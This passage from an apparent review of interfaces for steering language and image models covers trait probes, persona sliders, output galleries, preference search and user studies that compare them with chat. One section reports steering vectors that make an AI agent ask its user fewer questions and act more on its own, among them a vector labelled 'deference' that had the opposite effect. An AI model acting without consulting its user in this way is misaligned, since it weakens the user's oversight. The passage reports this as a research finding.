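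The guesses come from probes, simple classifiers that detect a pattern in the activations. To train them, the researchers had language models write thousands of conversations involving users of known age, gender and so on. They added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", to the end of each conversation and trained a probe on the activations at that point. These reading probes identified the right category in 94% to 98% of held-out conversations. The conversations were artificial, though, and may have contained more obvious clues than real ones.

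The arrows use a second set of probes, trained on the activations at the end of the user's last message. These control probes were slightly worse at identifying users' attributes but better at changing the chatbot's answers. The researchers asked 30 questions for each attribute and generated answers under opposite settings, such as adolescent and older adult. GPT-4 could tell which answer belonged to which setting 93% to 100% of the time with the control probes, and 80% to 93% with the reading probes. So the bar on the panel and the arrow beside it use different directions in the model, although they look like one control.

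That test showed that each setting recognisably changed the answers, which is a weak requirement. When the researchers asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. Someone who chose that setting to get cheaper suggestions would have received false information.

Nineteen people tried TalkTuner while planning a party outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. They used plain chat for one task, chat with the panel for another, and the panel with working controls for the third. After six turns, the guesses about their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Averaged over all turns, the guesses were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

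A wrong guess could still be informative. One man noticed that the panel listed him as a woman, and the chatbot was suggesting dresses. The label accurately showed how the chatbot was treating him, which he needed to know to correct it.

Nearly half of the participants used the controls to uncover biased answers. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his status to low and got one for eight days. Three people received more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Finding bias often lowered participants' trust in the chatbot, while accurate guesses raised it. Participants rated their wish to see the guesses at 6.1 out of 7, although some found them uncomfortable to look at. Chen and colleagues note that their sample was small and highly educated, and most of the participants were students or researchers. The study didn't test whether the controls helped participants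 make better decisions.

Karny and colleagues applied a similar idea to people designing their own chatbots. Their interface measures how far the activations produced by a designer's instructions point along each persona vector, and displays the results as a ring of traits, such as "empathetic" or "sycophantic". To test the scores, the researchers had an AI model write instructions for each trait at levels from 1 to 5. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the score for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination (making things up). These figures don't measure how well the scores matched the chatbot's later behavior.

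Eighty people then designed a chatbot for emotional support, some with the display and some without. Those who saw it revised their instructions no more often than the others, ended up with similar chatbots and were no more confident of predicting unintended behaviour. They reported more trust in the chatbot afterwards (5.6 out of 7, against 5.1), but the change in trust since the start of the study didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the display may not have been the cause. If it was, that would be worrying, because these people trusted the chatbot more without being better at anticipating what it would do.

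### One slider, several traits

*PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering a model only towards "nervous" also made it more careless, an effect 18% as large as the increase in nervousness. Users could probably tolerate this much leakage between traits, especially if the interface warned them about it.

A slider's side effects on safety are harder to notice. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that persona vectors may be partly entangled with a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In its tests, this entanglement mostly made models safer, but steering against sycophancy in a Llama model was an exception. Steering against hallucination in a model from the same family cut coherence to 40% at one setting, so a user who turned that slider all the way down might see fewer made-up claims because the text had stopped making sense. Each result comes from a single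 run.

Labels can also be entirely wrong. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, made vectors for five traits of an AI agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. Yap tested them in 50 scenarios where the agent could search the web, run code or ask the user for help. The autonomy vector worked well. At a strength of 2, it cut the average number of questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario, and the agent took many more actions by itself.

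The other vectors mostly affected how readily the agent acted without asking. Yap had chosen asking the user as the sign of deference, but the deference vector, at its most effective setting, made the agent ask less and do more on its own. A user who turned up a slider labelled "deference" would have got a less deferential agent.

The tool-use vector had a different fault. At a strength of 2, the share of scenarios in which the agent used no tools rose from 38% to 58%. At 3, the share fell to 26%, and the agent made about three times as many tool calls as it did without steering. Someone moving the slider up one notch at a time would have seen the agent skip tools more often at 2 and might have given up before reaching 3.

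Yap's probes gave little warning of these problems. The risk-calibration probe detected its trait as accurately as the tool-use probe, but its vector only made the agent ask fewer questions. A probe can find a pattern that accompanies a behaviour without causing it, so designers have to test what a slider does before they name it. For this agent, one slider labelled "acts without asking" could replace most of the five.

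## Prototypes that display a space of possible outputs

A slider is useful only if someone has chosen the right quality for it to control. Some prototypes instead produce dozens or thousands of outputs, arrange them by how they differ, and let the user choose. These prototypes are meant for people who know what they want only when they see it.

### Many answers to one prompt

A chatbot's reply is one sample from all the replies the model could have given, and one sample can mislead. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked a language model for a short biography of a made-up historical figure. Most of the figures were named Elara. Someone who saw only one biography would have had no reason to suspect that the name kept recurring.

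The tool GROVE merges many outputs into one graph. Each output is a path of words from left to right, and paths meet wherever outputs share a word or use similar ones. Twenty biographies might share a path through "Elara was a pioneering" and then split into "botanist", "engineer" and "aviator".

Reif and colleagues compared the graph with a plain list of the same outputs in three crowdsourced experiments. In the first, 47 people judged which of two sets of outputs was more diverse, and their accuracy was 12 percentage points higher with the graph. In the other two, 44 and 40 people answered more detailed questions, such as which name appeared most often or which of two prompts had produced a sentence. Their accuracy was about 6 and 10 points higher with the list. The researchers recommend offering both. Both versions showed many outputs, so the experiments didn't test whether seeing many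 is better than seeing one.

In the diversity experiment, the right answer was the set generated at the higher "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Temperature is an imperfect measure of diversity. When the researchers prompted a model to name a Greek god or goddess, the answer was Zeus at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and only the phrasing varied.

### How to build a map of outputs

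The basic method is older than language models. In *Design Galleries* (1997), Marks, Andalman and colleagues developed it for computer graphics, where artists spent hours adjusting settings and waiting to see the result. One of their galleries helped artists light a scene.

The software typically sampled 500 positions for a lamp and tried eight lamps at each, giving 4,000 combinations. It made a tiny picture for each one and compared the brightness of pixels to measure how much any two pictures differed. It then discarded the darkest pictures and chose a varied selection from the rest by repeatedly adding the picture that differed most from its closest match among those already chosen.

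The same rule works for emails. Suppose four drafts score 1, 2, 6 and 10 for friendliness, and the software picks the 1 first. It picks the 10 second because that is furthest from the 1. The 6 comes third because it is four points from the nearest draft already picked, the 10, while the 2 is only one point from the 1.

The lighting gallery kept 584 pictures. The artist first saw eight of them, and clicking on one opened eight similar ones, each of which opened eight more. The computer took about five hours to produce the full-size pictures, but it could do this overnight, before the artist started browsing. Other galleries in the paper instead placed similar pictures close together on a flat map.

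The gallery's creator, not the artist, had to decide which differences to measure, and this was the hardest part. For animations of a swinging pendulum, it took several attempts. With badly chosen measures, the software filled the gallery with useless variations, such as pendulums with extremely short rods spinning at enormous speed. Marks and colleagues considered all their finished galleries useful, but the only users they mention are a group of informal testers.

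The framework for visual parameter space analysis by Sedlmair and colleagues, introduced earlier, names six tasks that such displays can support. For the earlier grid of 25 emails, which vary in friendliness and length, they would be:

| Task | Question about the emails |
|---|---|
| Optimisation | Which draft is best? |
| Partitioning | What kinds of email are there, and at which settings does one kind turn into another? |
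| Fitting | Which settings would reproduce an email the user already has? |
| Outliers | Are any of the drafts strange? |
| Uncertainty | How reliable is the draft at each setting? |
| Sensitivity | Which setting changes the draft most? |

Sedlmair (2014) found the task of optimisation in 19 of the 21 papers on which the framework is based. People who revise one draft in a chat are also optimising, but chat helps little with the framework's other tasks, most of which require comparing several outputs.

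*PolyGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the map to image generators. The researchers sampled 20,000 artificial faces and placed similar ones together on a zoomable map. The user drags a circular lens across it, and the software generates a new face by mixing the ones under the lens. To make a face older, the user marks a group of younger faces and a group of older ones, and the software applies the difference between the groups to the chosen face. This difference is a latent direction like those in GANSpace, and it has the same weakness. At the far end of its range, the ageing direction also changed a woman's apparent gender. The researchers fixed this by adjusting the mix of younger faces.

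A flat map of four faces can show only a slice of the possible mixtures at once, because the proportions can vary in three independent ways and a screen has only two dimensions. Users can drag the faces around to reach other slices, but they have to know that the current layout leaves some mixtures out.

Li and colleagues tried a version of PolyGandr with one engineer, who designs structures that are cut from flat sheets and then unfold. In a 40-minute session, the engineer used the map to jump between very different shapes, which would otherwise have taken many manual edits. The engineer preferred to refine shapes by moving their corners directly. The map grouped shapes by their geometry, but engineers also need to know how stiff a structure is and whether it will buckle. One idea from the session was to arrange the map by such properties. Trying the tool with one expert helped identify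 what it lacks, but a single session without a comparison can't show that it is better than existing tools.

### Learning what the user likes

Some spaces of possible outputs are too large to browse. *Design Adjectives*, which presents a tool for visual designers, gives the example of a digital fish-scale material with 22 settings. Even with five levels per setting, it would have more than two quadrillion versions. Preference-guided search shows the user a few versions at a time and uses their choices to decide what to show next.

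The usual method is Bayesian optimisation. Suppose someone is adjusting the colours of a photo. The software assumes that every combination of settings has a hidden score for how much this person would like it. They usually pick the photo with the higher score, but not always. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes standard models of such choices, one of which is:

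P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the person picks A half the time. If A is one point ahead, they pick it 73% of the time, and if it is two points ahead, they pick it 88% of the time, so each choice is evidence about the scores. The software also assumes that similar settings have similar scores, which lets it estimate the score of every combination from a few choices. Its estimates are less certain for combinations unlike any the person has seen.

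The software then has to decide what to show next. Suppose the best photo so far has a score of 6. A slight variation on it would almost certainly score 6.2, while a very different version is equally likely to score 4 or 8. The expected improvement is 0.2 for the slight variation and 1 for the different version, because half the time the different version is two points better and the other half the person keeps the old photo. The software therefore shows the different version, updates its estimates after the person chooses, and repeats.

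Koyama's Sequential Line Search gives the person one slider in each round. According to *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025), the slider follows a line between two designs. If one design has a brightness of 4 and a warmth of 6, and the other has 8 and 2, the middle of the slider gives 6 and 4. The person drags the slider to the version they like best, and the software picks a new line for the next round.

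Koyama's later system, *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (2020), replaces the slider with a grid of pictures. The best design so far is always in the centre, and the most promising untried one is at a corner. The paper argues that this must work at least as well as earlier methods such as Sequential Line Search, because the grid covers a plane that includes all the designs they would have offered. This is true for a single round if the user finds the best design on the plane, but picking the best of many similar pictures may be harder than dragging one slider.

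These systems suit people who can't describe what they want, because they don't have to name the qualities that change. But a slider that changes brightness, warmth and contrast together teaches the user little about any of them. The search is also limited to the parameter space, so if the designer left out cropping, no number of choices will produce a cropped photo.

### Dimensions proposed by a language model

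A photo editor already has numerical settings, but a story or an essay doesn't. Several prototypes have a language model propose the dimensions.

In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) present a system that maps possible answers to open-ended questions such as "Should we fear death?" The user first chooses whether to treat death as total annihilation or as a transition to something else. Each choice leads to further decisions and eventually to an answer. The user can go back, choose differently and see where the two answers diverged. The software checks that the options at each decision are distinct and that none is missing, using standards that the researchers set with an expert in each field.

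Fifteen people tried the system for philosophy, poetry or writing guidelines for an AI assistant. They said it helped them see the decisions behind an answer. But they always used the ordinary method first, so any improvement could have come from having a second attempt. The philosophy participants, for example, wrote an essay after developing their ideas with ChatGPT, then revised it after using the new system.

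*Luminate* (Suh, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier system, was meant to stop writers from settling on the first idea they see. The problem seems real at least for designers, who described settling too early on a chatbot's first outputs in interviews for *NexusAI* (2026). When a writer asks Luminate for a story about a rabbit, the model first lists dimensions such as genre, setting and tone, with several values for each. The software picks a random value for every dimension, perhaps "mystery", "underwater" and "hopeful", and asks the model for a story that fits. It does this dozens of times and shows each story as a dot. The writer can sort the dots by one or two dimensions and zoom in from a title to keywords, a summary and the full text.

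Fourteen professional writers used Luminate for up to 25 minutes each, with 40 responses per prompt. Ten said they preferred it to their usual AI tools for creative writing, and all 14 liked having several options, although some found 40 overwhelming. The study had no chat condition, so all 14 compared Luminate with ChatGPT from memory. Eight writers then used it for about two weeks and still preferred it for brainstorming, but some had joined this second stage because they were already keen on the tool.

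It is also unclear how much the dimensions helped. On average, the writers looked at 13.8 responses but used the button for selecting dimensions only 1.8 times, and at least one never used it. They may mainly have liked getting many different stories, which a chatbot could provide as a list. Another problem, raised in *KinemaFX* (2025), is that systems like Luminate take no account of which outputs the user likes. Preference-guided search could address this.

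Ma, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond ChatBots*, used a model to divide up the task instead of the outputs. Their system, ExploreLLM, splits a request such as "I want to plan a trip to Tokyo" into cards for flights, accommodation, museums and so on. Each card opens a list of options to tick, and the system uses these choices in later suggestions. Eight people compared it with ChatGPT on a planning task. They found the structure helpful and said it was easier to get suggestions that suited them.

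In all these studies, the people who built the prototype also ran the test, and participants may have been polite about it. The results are good evidence that some people can use and enjoy these displays, but weak evidence that the displays lead to better stories, essays or trips.

### Who chooses the dimensions

Luminate's model sometimes generated poor dimensions. It always offered "creativity", running from least to most, although writers rarely want a less creative story. When someone asked what the world thinks of Peruvian food, it included gender as a dimension. Users can add their own dimensions, but they have to think of the missing ones themselves, which is the difficulty the system was supposed to remove.

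*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) tries to find the dimensions in the model's own behaviour. For each prompt, it generates 30 drafts and records the model's average activations for each draft. It then uses principal component analysis to find up to three directions in which the drafts vary most. A second model reads drafts from both ends of each direction and writes a slider label for that direction.

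In an earlier test of this method, eight people made 245 requests for style changes across 20 prompts. About 73% of the top two directions matched a request, but those directions covered only about 44% of the requests. Some labels also overlapped or were vague. A prompt about a night market produced the labels "Vivid", "Sensational" and "Atmosphere", and one for a team announcement produced a slider called "Tone".

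Mallavarapu and Gu also asked eight people to compare the discovered labels with ones suggested by a chatbot, GPT-5.6 Luna. Participants preferred the discovered set in 21 of 32 comparisons. They rated individual labels from the two sources about equally useful, but rated more of the discovered ones both useful and unexpected (29%, against 17%). They saw only the labels and did not use the sliders.

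Unlike most of these prototypes, DimSteer was compared directly with chat. Sixteen people revised short texts with both, using the same model. They took 3.2 minutes per task with the sliders and 5.7 with chat, reported less effort with the sliders, and felt about equally successful with both. Fifteen disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. But they split eight to eight on which interface they would rather use for their own writing. Those who preferred chat liked being able to say exactly what they wanted. This was harder in the DimSteer condition because the researchers told participants to rely on the sliders. No independent judges rated the finished texts.

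Finding dimensions this way can show how the model's answers usually differ, but not what they all leave out. If nearly every biography is about someone called Elara, the name hardly varies, so the software won't offer a slider for it. Luminate, by contrast, will put an underwater mystery on the map even if the model would almost never write one unprompted, so a varied map is no evidence that the model's usual answers are varied.

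The researcher's own choices can shape a map too. Li and colleagues made a second map, of 4,000 chairs from the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. The chairs clustered by style, largely because the prompts had asked for six particular styles. To see the model's usual range, the researchers would have had to ask for just "a chair" thousands of times. Even that would show only what the model tends to produce, so a user who wanted a hammock chair might still have to type the words.

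## Experiments on making and editing things

Researchers have given people the same job in chat and in another interface to test whether sliders and other controls help them get work done. People usually felt more in control with the alternative to chat and often worked faster, but there is much less evidence that they produced better work.

### Selecting the words to change

*DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2024) presents a prototype that keeps a text, program or drawing in a fixed place on the screen, with a prompt box nearby. Someone who wants to replace the word "ran" in a story selects it, types "synonym" and presses enter. The software sends the model the whole passage with a blank in place of the word and asks it only to fill the blank. The software then inserts the answer, so the rest of the story can't change, whereas a chatbot rewriting the passage might change other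 words too.

Users can also drag things into a prompt. To give a drawing of a flower a stem, they type "draw a line from here to there", then drop a petal onto "here" and a point on the canvas onto "there". The software gives every shape its own code, and it replaces "here" with the petal's code and "there" with the point's coordinates. In a text, where a phrase may occur several times, it puts labelled markers around the one the user chose.

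Each finished prompt becomes a button. A user who has typed "synonym" once can click the button and then click other words to replace them too. An undo button restores the previous version exactly.

Twelve people who had programmed and used ChatGPT before tried the prototype. They edited passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and *Frankenstein*, short JavaScript programs and simple drawings. Each person did 12 tasks with DirectGPT and 12 with a copy of ChatGPT, both running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Three-quarters of the tasks changed only part of the material, such as five words in a passage. The rest changed all of it, for example by putting a passage into the future tense.

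People took an average of 56 seconds per task with DirectGPT, compared with 1 minute 57 seconds with chat. They wrote fewer prompts (1.9 compared with 3.7), and their prompts were 72% shorter. They reached the three-minute time limit in 8% of tasks, compared with 35% with chat. They also rated their results as closer to the target (4.8 out of 5, compared with 3.9), but nobody else judged the results.

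For code, participants rated closeness almost the same with both interfaces. Some explained that code is easy to refer to in words. One had told ChatGPT to change "the first inner for loop". A novel has no such names for its parts, so a chat user has to write something like "the second 'pictures' in the first paragraph".

Chat also made the results harder to check. One participant said ChatGPT returned so much text that it was "basically impossible" to verify that only the right thing had changed. DirectGPT narrows this gulf of evaluation by highlighting what has changed.

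These advantages apply mostly to small, local edits. When a task affected the whole text, every participant typed a prompt without selecting anything. Masson and colleagues acknowledge that it can be easier to type "all red circles" than to select each circle. If most of their tasks had been of this kind, DirectGPT might have saved much less time.

The model is also very old. When participants asked it to remove the nose from a smiley face, it often removed the eyes as well, and such misunderstandings probably hurt the chat condition more. A current model would make fewer of them, which should narrow the gap. But a chat user would still have to describe which word to replace, and then check the rest of the text.

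### Turning words into widgets

Selecting a word does little to help someone who wants a whole email to sound slightly warmer. Zhang and colleagues tested their sliders and other widgets on this kind of problem in the experiment described earlier, in which 12 people tried to reproduce target texts with the widgets and by chat. Each participant did an email task with one interface and an explanation task with the other. They had 15 minutes per task to match three versions of a text, one after another, which differed in qualities such as tone, audience and format.

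A rater who did not know which interface had produced each text judged 36 texts from each. Texts made with the widgets met an average of 3.61 of the four target preferences, compared with 3.31 for those made by chat. The difference was statistically significant but small, partly because chat already met 83% of the preferences.

Participants' own ratings differed much more:

| Rating out of 7 | Widgets | Chat |
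|---|---|---|
| Conveying preferences | 6.00 | 4.75 |
| Adjusting and steering the output | 5.92 | 4.00 |
| Discovering new preferences | 6.00 | 3.08 |
| Understanding what caused a change | 6.25 | 3.25 |
| Comparing versions | 6.58 | 3.08 |

Every difference in the table was significant except the one for conveying preferences. With only 12 people, a real difference of 1.25 points could easily fail to reach significance, so this result doesn't show that chat is just as good for that. Still, the pattern makes sense, because someone can type "friendly" in either interface. The trouble with chat starts when they want the text to be more or less friendly. One participant had asked for a text half as long and received one a fifth as long.

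The prototype had several other features that the chat interface lacked, so the sliders may not explain all of its advantage. One button added suggestions to a bare prompt, such as making a blog post funny or including a table. All 12 participants valued it, and it probably explains much of the difference in discovering preferences. A chatbot could offer the same suggestions. The prototype also had a map of earlier drafts, which probably helped people compare versions, and a designer could put one beside a chat window.

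People's use of the widgets is better evidence that they wanted sliders. Over the matching tasks and a later session of free writing, they created 530 widgets, of which 277 (52%) were sliders. They adjusted the sliders 659 times, an average of more than twice each. They adjusted the 92 menus only 31 times, so at least 61 of them were never changed after being created. A menu that is never changed does little more than a typed phrase would, although eight participants said the menus had shown them possibilities they hadn't thought of.

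Eleven participants preferred the widgets for writing where style mattered, but eight said plain prompting was often better for simple, well-defined tasks. When the widget they needed didn't exist, five participants sometimes typed what they wanted into the prompt instead.

Sliders also took some learning. One participant pushed a slider for "professional" to its maximum first, because the middle settings meant little until they had seen the extreme. Three people found the coloured highlights too detailed because they judged tone from the whole text rather than from single words.

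### What each extra slider costs

In an online experiment with 138 people, Dang and colleagues measured how the number of sliders affects users. Participants saw two faces produced by an image generator and moved sliders until the first matched the second. They did this with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 sliders. The sliders had no labels, and each changed the face along a direction found with the GANSpace method.

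Each added slider increased the number of actions by about 19%, so going from three sliders to five means about 42% more actions. Each slider also added about 23 seconds to the task. With more sliders, the finished faces were less accurate, and people reported more effort and frustration. Everyone started with one slider and worked up to ten, so they had the most practice when they reached the hardest task. Without that practice, the effects of adding sliders might have been even larger.

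Participants did the whole series twice, once with plain sliders and once with five small preview images along each slider. With plain sliders, they tended to try each one in turn from the top, which at first moved the face further from the target. With previews, they were more likely to go straight to a slider that looked useful, and the number of actions levelled off at around three or four sliders.

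The previews did not make people significantly faster or more accurate overall, though accuracy fell slightly less steeply with previews as the number of sliders grew. The previews may have saved people time that they then spent looking at the images, which took between 0.7 and 2.5 seconds to update. Most people who commented on the two designs still preferred the previews.

Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once. They consider this limit cautious because sliders are easier to use when people understand what they control. Participants asked for labels more often than any other improvement. But sliders could take more effort to use for text than for faces, because people can judge a face at a glance, whereas a writer has to read a new draft after every change. The experiment didn't include chat, so it doesn't show how many sliders there would have to be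 before typing became easier.

### Choosing controls for each request

An interface can keep the number of controls low by showing only those that suit the request. In *Dynamic Prompt Middleware*, Drosos, Williams and colleagues (2025) compared controls that a language model generates for each prompt with a fixed set of controls. Sixteen people used both to produce explanations of things such as a spreadsheet formula, Python code and a long text.

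For example, when a user asked for an explanation of a formula, the model might let them choose the level of detail and whether to learn to apply the formula or to fix it. Each click produced a new explanation. Users could also type "I want to control the structure" and get a new set of options. The fixed version showed the same general options for every request.

Participants rated the generated controls as more effective for steering the explanation (6.4 out of 7, against 5.8), and they felt less need for further control. But they did not report significantly better understanding of the material or more confidence that they could answer questions about it, and the researchers did not test whether they could.

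In one of the six tasks, explaining Python code, people found the fixed options more helpful than the generated ones. This could be a real weakness of the generated options, but each participant did each task only once, so the result compares eight people with eight others. Six such comparisons also have about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result when no real differences exist.

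In both versions, participants found it hard to predict what an option would do. One saw no difference between explanations for a "beginner" and an "intermediate" reader until they changed the length from "short", which had left the model no room to vary anything else. Several people thought finer controls would be worse, because they wouldn't be able to predict the effect of a small change. The people who made 277 sliders for Zhang and colleagues evidently felt differently, perhaps because most of them were adjusting qualities such as tone, where small differences are easier to imagine.

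Drosos and colleagues left out a plain chat condition because an earlier survey of 38 employees at a large software company had found that they strongly wanted control. But people who want control could still get an equally good explanation by typing a follow-up question. The experiment suggests that generated controls feel better to use than fixed ones, but it didn't test whether either is better than chat.

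### Seeing what the model decided

A short prompt leaves most decisions to the model, and users may not know which ones it made. *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lists these decisions in a form for people designing app screens. The form has fields for the product's purpose and audience, its visual style, what each screen does, and details such as buttons. Users can fill in whichever fields they care about, or type a paragraph and have GPT-5 sort it into fields.

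After another model generates the screen, GPT-5 examines it and fills in the fields the user left blank. Someone who asked only for a "playful" style might learn that the model had interpreted this as bright gradients, rounded corners and bold type. The system also draws a graph of how the fields relate and marks conflicts, such as a request for a design that is both minimalist and full of information.

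Fourteen designers, software engineers and product managers compared the system with a chat interface that used the same model to generate screens. Some tasks had detailed requirements and others were open-ended, and participants revised each design at least three times. They rated the system's form higher than chat on every question, but the gap was larger for ease of making changes (6.0 out of 7, compared with 3.7 for chat) than for how well the result matched their goal (5.6, compared with 4.9). The researchers did not measure the quality of the finished screens.

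Five participants complained that chat changed things they had not mentioned. One asked for a change to the top of a screen and found that the buttons at the bottom had changed colour. The form-based system reduced this problem by sending the model the existing code and an exact list of the changed fields. A chatbot could send the model similar information without showing it to the user, so this benefit may not depend on the form. The form also came with suggestions and checks from GPT-5, while the chat interface had only an automatic prompt improver.

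Forms caused some problems too. Participants had trouble at first distinguishing "design style" from "visual mood", and some found that a long description lost its nuances when the system divided it into fields. Several also wanted to adjust the design directly on the screen.

### When typing is faster

Chat did better in an experiment with large sets of objects. In *A Hybrid GUI-LLM Interface Paradigm for 3D Scene Customisation*, Valadez, Avina and Signer (2026) had 12 people change the appearance of a 3D model of about 15,000 buildings in Tokyo. A simple task was to make all the school buildings blue, and a harder one was to colour homes by height and draw lines from schools to the nearest hospitals.

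In the graphical version, people used menus and text fields to set conditions, such as a height of more than 50 metres, and then chose what to do to the buildings that met them. This is closer to a rule editor than to direct manipulation, since people didn't have to click on each building. In the typed version, a language model turned a sentence into the same conditions and actions. Participants could see the result but could change it only by writing another prompt. A third version let people both type prompts and use the menus.

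| Interface | Average time per task | First session | Third session | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing only | 134.5 s | 129 s | 120 s | 1 person |
| Both | 164.5 s | 181 s | 140 s | 8 people |
| Menus and fields only | 202.2 s | 287 s | 169 s | 3 people |

Typing took a third less time than the menus. This is what one would expect from Cohen's argument about the strengths of language, and it counts against the claim that forms do equally well when their fields fit the task. But typing's lead shrank with practice, from 158 seconds in the first session to 49 in the third. The figures for each session are rough because they come from only three to five people per interface.

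Typing was fastest even though the model made many mistakes. Its output needed correction in 33 of 48 tasks, usually because the model had left out a necessary step, and participants noticed 27 of these errors. The recorded times slightly understate how long typing took, because when the model produced output the software couldn't read, the researcher paused the clock while the participant tried again.

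Ten of the 12 participants nevertheless ranked typing last, and ten said the menus gave them the most control. In a final task with no time limit, nobody relied on typing alone, and ten people chose to combine typing with the menus. They generally typed a request first, then adjusted the result with the menus. Some also used prompts to find out what the system could do.

Participants changed their wording as they worked. Someone might begin with "colour houses" and later write "colour objects whose 'usage' equals 'housing'", having learned the names the software used. Participants had started to learn a syntax, although avoiding syntax is supposed to be one of the main advantages of ordinary language.

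The menus may also have helped people check the model's work. Participants who started with the menus or the combined version noticed 93% of the model's errors, against 54% for those who started with typing. This difference fell just short of significance, and the test is questionable. Valadez and colleagues used tests designed for separate groups of people, although every participant used all three interfaces. For completion times, they also counted each person's four tasks with an interface as if four different people had done them. Both choices make the reported significance levels unreliable but don't affect the average times.

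### Targets, habits and old models

Several of these experiments gave people a target, which favours precise controls over conversations that help people work out what they want. Zhang and colleagues also built their targets from the kinds of preference they had designed their widgets to handle, such as tone and audience. But they took care to choose targets that people could reach with either interface, and they wrote the targets with the help of the chat version.

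Habit also complicates the comparison. In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed four of their own studies, of in-car assistants and image tools for designers, and identified five challenges, one of which was that participants rely on familiar ways of interacting. Practice with chatbots should have helped the chat condition, but some habits slow people down. In the DirectGPT experiment, eight people talked to the copy of ChatGPT as if it were a person, with thanks, encouragement or questions meant to make it notice its mistakes. They stopped when they switched to DirectGPT, and this change accounts for some of the difference in the length of their prompts.

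Novelty can have the opposite effect, since people may be impressed by a tool simply because it seems advanced. Ratings from a single session can't distinguish this effect from a lasting benefit. Novelty affects timings and independent scores less.

Another challenge on the list is telling a fault in the interface from a fault in the model. A generative model can give one participant a good answer and another a poor one, even if both type the same words. With only a dozen people, a few chance failures by the model can make the interface look bad. The researchers recommend recording events such as false statements and delays, so that others can see what each participant had to deal with. In the 3D experiment, for example, participants may have disliked typing because it gave them less control, or because the model got more than two-thirds of their requests wrong.

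A better model would probably have helped the typed version most, since people who used only the menus did not depend on a model. DirectGPT's lead would probably shrink for the same reason. The effect on sliders is harder to predict, because a stronger model might follow a vague request more sensibly but also respond more evenly to a slider.

The experiments that compared chat with an alternative were also small, with 12 to 16 participants each, mostly young people comfortable with technology. The much larger GANSlider experiment compared sliders only with other sliders. Small samples matter less for large effects, such as DirectGPT halving the time per task, but they leave a lot of doubt about a difference of 0.3 points out of 4.

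That small difference is also the only result here in which someone other than the participants judged texts made with widgets and by chat. For DirectGPT and the app screens, the evidence of better results comes from participants rating their own work. A more realistic experiment would have people write emails they needed to send, with a current model in both conditions, and ask the recipients which ones they preferred.

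## Experiments comparing written rules with examples and prompts

Someone filtering the comments under a video has to decide in advance how to treat comments that nobody has written yet, whereas someone revising an email can read the result before sending it. The person filtering can write rules, label examples for a system to learn from, or write a prompt describing what they want removed. Most platforms let users filter content by keyword, which is a simple kind of rule. Some also offer a sensitivity slider for a category such as racism, but the slider doesn't help much if the user defines racism differently from the platform.

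### How a rule editor works

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* describes a comment filter in which each rule has one or two conditions, and a comment must meet all of them to match the rule. Each condition is a list of phrases. A rule against political insults might require one phrase from a list of insults and one from a list of parties. The user can add an exception, for example to keep comments about gun rights, and can have a language model suggest similar phrases.

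An exception stops its own rule from removing a comment, but another rule can still remove it. Every rule in this editor removes comments, so the order of the rules doesn't matter. AutoMod, a more complicated tool for Reddit's moderators, also has rules that approve comments, so it needs an order of precedence for comments that match both kinds of rule. The researchers left out approval rules because combining them with exceptions could confuse people.

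Beside the rules, a preview lists sample comments and marks the ones the filter would remove. It also shows which phrase triggered which rule.

### Three ways to repair a filter

Suppose a video about gun control attracts threats, and its creator writes a rule that removes any comment containing "shoot" or "kill". The rule would remove "Where did you shoot this video?" but keep "Someone should pay her a visit tonight."

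The creator could correct both mistakes with rules by adding an exception for "video" and a second rule for "pay her a visit". But "I'll shoot everyone in this video" now gets through, and so does "We know where she lives."

With labelled examples, the creator marks the first comment "keep" and the second "remove", without having to explain why, and the system retrains. But two labels may change very little, or the system may wrongly learn, for example, that comments containing "tonight" are threats.

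With a prompt, the creator could write "Remove threats, including veiled ones, but keep harmless uses of violent words." This would probably fix both mistakes and catch "We know where she lives". It might also remove "This law will get people killed", which is an argument and not a threat. The creator can't tell from rereading the prompt whether it would.

### Which method worked best

The researchers who built the rule editor compared these three methods in an experiment with 37 people who had no programming experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants imagined that their videos about gun control had gone viral. Each first labelled 100 real YouTube comments "keep" or "remove", and the researchers judged each person's filters against that person's labels. Participants then built a filter with each method, in random order, with 15 minutes for each. The prompts ran on a 2023 version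 of GPT-4.

Participants wanted to remove an average of 35 of the 100 comments. Suppose a filter removes 40 comments, and 28 of them are among those 35. Its precision, the share of removals that were right, is 28/40, or 70%. Its recall, the share of unwanted comments it caught, is 28/35, or 80%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is about 75%. The table shows how far prompts were ahead of the other methods, in percentage points:

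| Comparison | Measure | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus rules | Precision | 3.1 | −1.6 | −2.3 |
| | Recall | 27.7 | 27.0 | 23.2 |
| | F1 | 15.5 | 13.3 | 10.5 |
| Prompts minus labels | Precision | 13.1 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| | Recall | 19.0 | 22.7 | 20.5 |
| | F1 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 14.1 |

All the differences in recall and F1 were statistically significant. At five minutes, the only significant difference in precision was between prompts and labels. At the end, precision was 9.7 points higher with rules than with labels, which was also significant.

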